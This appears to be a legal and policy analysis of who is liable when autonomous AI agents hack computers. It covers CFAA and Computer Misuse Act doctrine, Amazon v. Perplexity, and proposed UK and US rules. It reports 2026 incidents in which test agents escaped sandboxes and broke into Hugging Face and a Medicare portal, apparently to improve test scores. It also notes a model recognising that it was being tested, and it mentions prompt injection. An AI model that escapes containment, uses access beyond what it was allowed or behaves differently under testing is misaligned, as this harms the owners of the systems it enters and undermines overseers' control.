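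The fraudster is guilty even if the agent fails. The CFAA punishes attempts and conspiracies like completed offences, and the offence under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is complete once the agent makes a computer do something aimed at getting in. Section 1 doesn't require the fraudster to have a particular computer in mind, so an order to break into any shop with weak security is enough.

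The agent's developer is harder to prosecute. A conspiracy requires an agreement, and an AI company that forbids hacking has not agreed to it. Section 3A could apply to a company that supplies a program that it believes is likely to be used for an offence. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that a few customers will misuse it, but may not believe that any particular customer is likely to. Someone who removed a model's safeguards and advertised the model to criminals would have a much weaker defence.

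US policy concentrates on misuse that a person directs. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told the attorney general to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes. Prosecutors' main difficulty is likely to be arresting suspects. For example, Anthropic believed that the Chinese state backed the spies who used Claude Code in 2025, so they are unlikely to be arrested.

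### An agent breaks in during a lawful task

The researchers whose agent broke into the Medicare portal had asked it to look into public spending on medicine. According to the published account, none of them meant it to enter a closed system or knew that it had. The (a)(2) and section 1 offences therefore both fail because nobody intended the access. The section 1 offence also fails because nobody knew the access was unauthorised.

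The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), about a program that did far more harm than its author expected. In 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security and meant the worm to spread unnoticed. But it copied itself much faster than he had calculated and crashed computers at universities and military sites across the United States.

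Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the word "intentionally" in the version of the CFAA then in force applied only to the access. It upheld his conviction even though the worm selected its route automatically and needed no further instructions.

The Morris case shows that a person can be guilty of hacking through a program they no longer control. Under the decision, prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant intended the damage, but they must still prove that the defendant intended the access. Morris designed his worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI's researchers put their agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents out of other people's computers.

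A user's legal position would change if they found out what the agent was doing. Someone who sees in the log that an agent is trying stolen passwords, and tells it to keep going, can hardly deny intending what follows. Users are safer from prosecution if they never read the log, which gives them an unfortunate incentive not to monitor their agents.

### A user permits an agent that the website forbids

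A shopper might let an agent use their account even though the shop bans agents. The dispute is then over whether the shopper or the shop can authorise the agent's access.

#### *Van Buren* and the open gate

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against department policy. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database and the policy restricted only his reasons for using it.

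The court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up, allowing access, or down, blocking it. If a company lets an agent read its payroll folder for an audit and the agent uses the folder to write a gossipy email, this may break the company's rules, but the gate was up. The gate would be down if the agent used a manager's password to open a folder it was locked out of.

The justices worried that a broader reading would make much everyday computer use a crime. But they did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or policy can too. This question matters when a shop's terms of service ban agents.

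#### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

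On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the customers' permission was irrelevant because Amazon had not given its own. The judge relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, about a rival social network that gathered data from Facebook with its users' consent. The appeals court had held that once Facebook told the company to stop, the company needed Facebook's permission as well.

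Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to a report of the hearing carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers, and Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August, the court cancelled the order. It found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant runs in a browser on the customer's machine. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send the assistant instructions, but its servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers either, because it is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

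The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent.

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity was the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

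The judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them, not whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether websites will now sue users instead.

#### The Harvard criticism

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a 2026 commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, Zefang Wu accepts the ruling's outcome but objects that it depends on where the software runs. Two agents could make the same purchase, one running on the shopper's laptop and the other on a virtual computer hosted by the AI company. The ruling protects the company behind the first agent, but the company behind the second may itself be the one accessing the shop. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works on its own virtual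 computer, and the industry is moving that way.

Zefang Wu proposes that courts instead ask whom the agent is acting for. If it is carrying out the user's task, the company behind it should inherit the user's permission, unless the website can show that the company used the access for its own ends. For example, an AI company could use a customer's login to buy them a kettle, but not to collect prices for a product of its own.

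This is a better test than the server's location, which the shopper may not know and which doesn't matter to the shop. But a website can't see the user's instructions, so it may struggle to prove that the company had its own project. Zefang Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and obtain more evidence during a lawsuit.

When prompt injection redirects an agent, for example through hidden text on a web page, the agent is no longer carrying out a task for either the user or the AI company. The proposed exception covers only the AI company's own purposes, so it is unclear who would be responsible for the access.

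Neither approach helps with the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents used credentials that some of the site's users had left exposed, and none of those users had given the agents a task.

For US banks that block agents, the Ninth Circuit's ruling weakens one legal claim against AI companies whose software runs on the customer's computer. The banks can still use technical blocks or close a customer's account. British banks may have a stronger position, because liability under the Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the person in charge of the system has consented to that kind of access. A bank could argue that it consents to customers logging in themselves but not through an agent. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the customer knew the bank had not consented to access through an agent.

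### The dispute over the 2026 intrusions

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI or Anthropic committed a crime when their agents broke into other organisations. The FBI had not announced any investigation by late September. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone in AI who breaks criminal law.

#### Can recklessness replace intent?

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, base the main argument for liability on the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B). OpenAI told a highly capable model to exploit weaknesses in software, switched off its safeguards and left one indirect connection to the internet, so a prosecutor could argue that the company disregarded a known risk.

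The wording of the offence is a problem for this argument, because recklessness relates only to the damage. Suppose an agent escapes from a badly built sandbox and deletes a stranger's files. The developer may have been reckless about both the escape and the deletion, but (a)(5)(B) requires the unauthorised access to be intentional, and no degree of carelessness meets that requirement.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill this gap. In *Morris*, the defendant meant his worm to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a remote software update unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system, but Porsche chose to send the update, so the access was deliberate. The court in *Bowen* decided only that the owner had alleged enough for the case to continue.

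Above the Law compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes isn't automatically a crime. It argues that developers routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and that OpenAI tried to contain its agents. The comparison is fair about the test's purpose. It is less helpful to OpenAI on whether the company took enough care, because it resumed testing after several warnings that its containment was failing.

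Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they reduce safeguards, since a written risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same document could hurt a company if it shows that staff foresaw an escape and went ahead without fixing the problem.

#### Leonard Bailey's doubts

Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The department's guidance supports his view, because it requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack ended.

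Bailey also doubts that amending the CFAA would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A rule written for language models might not cover the next kind of program, or might cover harmless ones.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks a criminal case would probably fail. He says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and building or prompting the system anyway (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

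#### What if the agent were an employee?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment containing a confession.

The comparison with an employee is powerful because US companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. An employee who broke into Hugging Face to improve a test score would have intended the access, and the law could attribute that intent to OpenAI. But the Ninth Circuit has held that an agent is a tool, whereas an employee is a person who can commit a crime. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be hard to attribute this to the company.

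Ohm seems to accept this. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the hearing, describes him as saying that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for hacking without human intent. In his comparison, the outcome depends heavily on whether a person or a program took the same steps.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* could help prosecutors show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. If an agent is a tool, its user is the one accessing the computer. OpenAI both developed and used its agents, and it ran them on its own systems, so a court could treat their access as OpenAI's. The court would still have to find that OpenAI acted intentionally.

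#### Does repetition create knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that AI companies can no longer claim they didn't know their agents might behave this way, because only the first company to have such an incident could say that. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed intrusions by their models since OpenAI's announcement.

A company can know that break-ins happen without knowing that a particular one will. Anthropic found six in 141,006 test runs. If it repeated all the tests unchanged, and each run had the same independent chance of a break-in, the probability of at least one would be:

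$$1-\left(1-\frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{141{,}006}\approx 99.8\%$$

The company would be almost certain that some run would break into a real system, even though any single run would be very unlikely to. The Justice Department's guidance concerns what a defendant knew about the access in question, so a high overall probability may not be enough to show knowledge. The case for knowledge would be much stronger if the company could predict which test would go wrong. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from the same exercise, so a company that reran that exercise unchanged would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

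Kajunju's argument is therefore stronger for negligence, which depends on whether harm was foreseeable, than for a crime that depends on intent.

#### Rewriting the offence

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, concludes that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

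According to 葉, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knew their agents would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents were capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

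The developer's test would close the gap that *Morris* left, because a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the access. It would also be a big change for a criminal law, since "should have known" is a negligence standard. Almost every leading model can now hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. A developer that released a capable model with thorough safeguards would need some assurance about what level of precaution was enough.

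### Claims that do not require intent

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for the harm even without intending it, he told Tucker. His example fits civil law, in which a victim sues for compensation, better than it fits the CFAA.

#### Negligence and product liability

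In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused their loss. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil cases over agents would most likely be negligence claims, and that further incidents would make it easier to argue that a break-in was foreseeable. OpenAI's earlier warnings would be useful evidence of foreseeability.

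But hacking victims often lose only the time and money they spend on investigation and repairs. Courts in England and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The CFAA counts these costs as a loss and lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But victims must first prove a violation, which again requires intent, and the CFAA expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. A company that suffers only financial loss from a hack caused by someone else's negligence may therefore have no claim under either the CFAA or negligence law.

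Product liability makes companies responsible for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act to settle this for AI by classifying AI systems as products (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive already counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a hacked business.

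These rules suit agents that companies sell to the public, since product liability traditionally applies to those who sell or distribute a product. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. Third parties such as Hugging Face also have no contract with the developer under which they could sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers.

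#### Blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove negligence or another recognised wrong, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. In a criminal case, prosecutors still have to prove intent.

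English law may reach a similar result without a new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on law and technology, consulted in January 2026 on a draft statement about AI harms. According to the draft, an AI system can't be liable because it is not a legal person, but people and companies can be liable under ordinary rules such as negligence.

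The draft also rejects treating an AI system as an employee whose wrongs automatically become the employer's. Ohm's comparison would therefore have little direct effect in an English civil court. A claimant would have to show that the company itself did something wrong, such as failing to test the sandbox.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

A victim may also decide not to sue. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hugging Face depends on good relations with the companies that use its platform, and a lawsuit could take years.

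A public authority can bring its own case. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Because the allegation concerns OpenAI's precautions, the state can rely on the warnings in May, June and July and need not show that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

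### Does the law act only after harm?

Computer-misuse law can apply before any damage is done, so the criticism sometimes made that it arrives too late is wrong if taken literally. Under section (a)(2) of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, reading someone else's files is a crime even if the intruder damages nothing. Section 1 of the UK Computer Misuse Act applies before the intruder has read anything. Both countries punish attempts. Section 3A of the UK act also covers people who write or supply a hacking program, even if no one has used it yet.

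These early offences all require a guilty mind, so they cover little beyond misuse that a person directs. Legally, nobody attempted to enter the Medicare portal, because nobody at OpenAI intended to. Section 3A has a less obvious gap. It covers programs meant or likely to be used to commit an offence under the Act, but an agent's break-in may not be an offence if no person had the required intent. A developer who thought its agent was likely to break into computers by itself might therefore fall outside the section.

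The CFAA also lets courts in civil cases order a defendant to stop, and Amazon obtained such an injunction about four months after it sued. But only someone who has already suffered damage or loss from a violation can seek one, so these injunctions are better at preventing a second intrusion than a first. Amazon knew whom to sue, but someone who discovers a strange login may not know which company's agent was responsible.

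Another obstacle is that a victim may learn of a break-in only when the developer reports it, as happened with the Medicare portal. *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a site for sharing code, in May 2026. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found out.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to do so. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only the most serious incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that costs its victim $100,000 is far below that threshold, even if it reveals a weakness that could later cause a catastrophe. Without a report, the victim and prosecutors may never learn that there is a case to bring.

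Consumer-protection law lets regulators act earlier. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can therefore act before the injury occurs, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Some experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the FTC could use its powers against companies whose agents hack others. It would have to show a likely injury to consumers, which is easier if an agent exposes customers' data than if it copies a company's test files.

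The FTC opened such an inquiry in the summer of 2026. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. The commission usually responds to an unfair practice by ordering the company to change it, with fines if the company disobeys, so it could require better containment before another agent escapes.

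## Rules that apply before harm occurs

An order from the Federal Trade Commission binds only the company the agency investigated. A general rule can make every developer take precautions before anything goes wrong, but it also imposes costs on companies whose agents would never have harmed anyone. The case for such a rule therefore depends on how much harm the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution already prevents.

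### When the threat of liability is enough

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats offenders as people who compare what they would gain from a crime with the punishment they expect. The expected punishment is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of a £1 million fine deters about as much as a certain fine of £100,000. Investigations are expensive and fines are cheap to collect, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

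The same reasoning applies to a company deciding how much to spend on safety. Suppose a £5 million precaution, such as a better sandbox, would cut the chance that a firm's agents cause a £200 million loss from 10% to 2%. The expected loss falls from £20 million to £4 million, so the precaution saves £16 million, more than three times its price. But the firm counts only the losses it expects to pay for. If it expects to be held liable for only a quarter of losses, the precaution saves it just £4 million, and it does not buy it.

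More generally, a firm that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if:

$$q\,(p_0-p_1)\,\min(D,A) > c$$

Here q is the chance that liability follows a loss, p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are the chances of a loss without and with the precaution, D is the damages a court would award, A is the most the firm can pay, and c is the cost of the precaution. In the example, q has to be above 5/16, or about 31%.

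Following Becker, a court could make up for missed cases by awarding four times the loss, but only if the firm has the money.

| Chance of liability | Damages | Most the firm can pay | Firm's average saving | Buys the £5m precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £200m | £1bn | £16m | Yes |
| 25% | £200m | £1bn | £4m | No |
| 25% | £800m | £1bn | £16m | Yes |
| 25% | £800m | £100m | £2m | No |

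The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which makes sense if the firm understands its risks better than a regulator does. A regulator might require the same £5 million precaution from a firm whose risk would fall only from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution would then prevent £1.6 million of harm on average, wasting £3.4 million. AI developers usually know more than regulators because they have the models and the records. But OpenAI's incident response leaders did not understand why the messages between its agents mattered. A public body that tests several companies' models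 may recognise a problem that one company has overlooked.

A large developer could easily pay for the investigation and repairs after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But most small businesses that deploy agents could not pay for the damage from a market crash, and neither could a saver whose agent account holds $1,700.

The biggest weakness of relying on liability for agents is probably that those responsible for harm may never be sued. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Hugging Face, which did notice, chose not to sue. Investors who lose money to colluding programs may never find out.

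Lawsuits after harm are cheaper to administer than inspections before it, because courts have little to do until someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit careful firms as well as careless ones. This counts against slow, detailed inspections, but hardly against automatic controls such as pre-trade checks, which delay an order by a fraction of a second.

Liability should work well when a wealthy company's agent causes an obvious loss to a victim who is willing to sue, but it works badly when the harm is hidden or too large for anyone to pay for. Shavell concluded that countries often do best to use both liability and regulation, because a regulator's minimum standard applies even to firms that don't fear lawsuits, while liability gives other firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

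### What the law requires so far

Few binding duties deal specifically with what AI agents might do. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Precaution | Binding | Proposed, voluntary or advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | A power to require tests in a UK bill; voluntary testing in the UK and US |
| Incident reporting | EU and California, for serious incidents | A UK bill with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours |
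| Containment | EU, within a general duty to reduce serious risks | Advice from cybersecurity agencies |
| Emergency shutdown | EU, for firms that trade with algorithms | UK amendments on data centres and AI systems |

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties mainly cover models that companies put on the market.

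#### Testing before release

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

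In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the tests are, and developers that haven't taken part can't prepare to meet the standard.

Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, is also voluntary. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining models before release. The UK's AI minister later told Parliament that the government had needed talks with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The institute has since resumed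 testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the episode shows how easily it can lose access that no one is legally required to give.

On 19 October, the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health care. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer was based abroad.

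The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A test before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including weak controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. Test results can also be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often seemed to do.

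#### Incident reporting

Under the UK bill, a regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter reports that the duty would also cover serious breaches that hadn't yet disrupted a service. Data centre operators and some digital service providers would also have to notify customers likely to have been adversely affected.

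The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of what such a deadline could achieve. If OpenAI had been under a 24-hour duty from 12 August, by which time its security team had recorded the breach, Services Australia would have been told four weeks earlier. The agency would still have waited nearly eight weeks after the break-in, because the deadline doesn't start until someone notices the breach.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies also monitor their agents as they run. She added that the success of reporting depends on which organisations it covers and how the law defines an incident. The UK bill's deadlines apply to the organisations it regulates, so an AI developer would not necessarily have to report a break-in by its own agent.

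The government is also considering how organisations could report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a report in May or June might have led an outside expert to question the tests before they resumed. But agents often probe barriers, so a vague definition of a near miss could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports.

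Australia, where the Medicare breach happened, has relied mostly on existing law. Its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 opted for existing laws and a new safety institute instead. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government was planning tougher rules, but those plans have no legal force yet.

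#### Containment

Most standards for containing agents are advisory. The NCSC recommends restricting what agents can access, running them in robust sandboxes and recording their actions, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also recommends keeping the ability to "pull the plug" quickly. Turner, writing for the technology site Digit, describes this as interim advice that the agency issued after several incidents, ahead of formal guidance.

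Nobody can fine a company just for ignoring a national cybersecurity agency's advice, but the advice may make liability more effective by showing what reasonable care involves. For example, a court deciding a negligence claim could ask why the company had no sandbox when the agency recommended one.

In the Cabinet Office announcement, the minister also appealed directly to developers: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The appeal is not binding, and the parliamentary committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release as another of the ten gaps.

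#### Emergency shutdown

Members of both houses have tried to give ministers such a power. An amendment by the Labour MP Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. It would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

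- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important network.
- An AI system had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The amendment applies whether or not the AI system acted autonomously, so the minister wouldn't have to find out whether anyone had intended the harm. This avoids the main weakness of computer-misuse law. But the threshold is so high that neither the Medicare breach nor the theft of private code from Hugging Face would have met it.

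Sobel's proposal would also require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The exercises matter because staff under pressure may not respond as planned, as when Knight Capital's employees ignored 97 warning emails. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

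The Commons had not considered this amendment by 3 June. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords. In November, the committee still counted the power to halt AI systems as missing.

### Preventing a crash before agents cause one

Financial regulators have more experience than AI regulators with preventive rules, but they wrote most of them for conventional trading programs. In her June speech, Breeden of the Bank of England raised ideas to explore for AI agents, none of which is a rule. She suggested studying agents in simulated markets, then considering whether to include public goals in their objectives and whether to stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI caused a crash.

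The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have begun a joint simulation, *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026). Researchers will have language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The results could help explain why earlier herding experiments disagreed. Regulators could also use the simulation to test a limit before imposing it, though the models may behave differently with real money.

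Public goals are harder to design. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents pushed the price down by almost 10%, but each made only 1/400 of the sales. If an agent's score counted only its own effect on the price, it would be penalized for a fall of about 0.025%, which is too little to change its decision. The score would have to reflect what all the agents were doing, which a single agent usually can't see.

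Firms also have little reason to add such goals voluntarily. Byrd's methods for discouraging spoofing cut his program's profit by about two-thirds, and a firm that accepted a similar loss alone would fall behind its rivals. A rule that applied to every firm would remove this disadvantage, which is a good argument for regulation even where firms know more than the regulator.

A market-wide stop requires less knowledge of how agents work, but an exchange would have to decide whether to stop everyone or only agents. If it stopped only agents, other investors could keep trading, but it would need a reliable way to identify agents' orders. The exchange would also need a better trigger than the price band in Wang and Saxena's simulation, which never paused trading after the fake headline.

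Breeden thought regulators should expect more cyberattacks that disrupt several firms at once. She asked whether banks should keep separate backup systems, or be able to take over each other's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks prepared to do in 2022. These measures could keep customers from losing access to their money after a break-in, though they wouldn't prevent the break-in itself.

International work is at an early stage. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The board can't make law, so its final recommendations will bind firms only where national authorities adopt them. The UK Treasury also plans to consult on how payment rules should treat agents.

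### Arguments against acting early

#### Early rules may freeze poor standards

Technical standards can go out of date quickly. If the length of the software tasks that AI can finish doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold while a standard that takes two years is being written. A test that the standard requires might be far too easy by the time the standard is finished.

This is a better reason to keep technical details out of a statute than to have no statute. The EU requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. That rule predates today's AI agents but still suits them, because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. The UK amendment leaves details to later regulations, which ministers can change more easily than a statute.

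That flexibility reduces democratic control. Smith objects that the government introduced its clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little chance to examine very broad powers. An expiry date or a compulsory review would address part of this objection, because ministers would have to defend the rules again.

#### Small firms may bear most of the burden

A start-up can't spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over millions of customers, as a large developer can. In a February debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), one speaker said that businesses already struggled with legal uncertainty and costs. The speaker added that unclear reporting duties would burden both companies and regulators, which lack the resources to enforce existing rules.

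The minister, Narayan, answered a similar concern by saying that the bill focuses mainly on large and medium-sized technology service providers and treats small businesses proportionately (Parallel Parliament, 2026). There is little direct evidence yet of what the rules would cost a small firm.

The earlier example shows why it matters which firms a rule covers. The £5 million precaution produces a net gain of £11 million at a high-risk firm and a net loss of £3.4 million at a low-risk one. A rule that covers both kinds is worthwhile only if at least 24% of the firms are high-risk. Firm size is a crude guide to risk, because a tiny company can run an agent on one of the most capable models. It would often be better to put the duty on the developer, or on the broker or bank that connects the agent to its systems, since each can protect many small users at once.

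#### National rules may miss foreign and open models

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that US and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them. Breeden cited estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and warned that people can get around the open models' safeguards.

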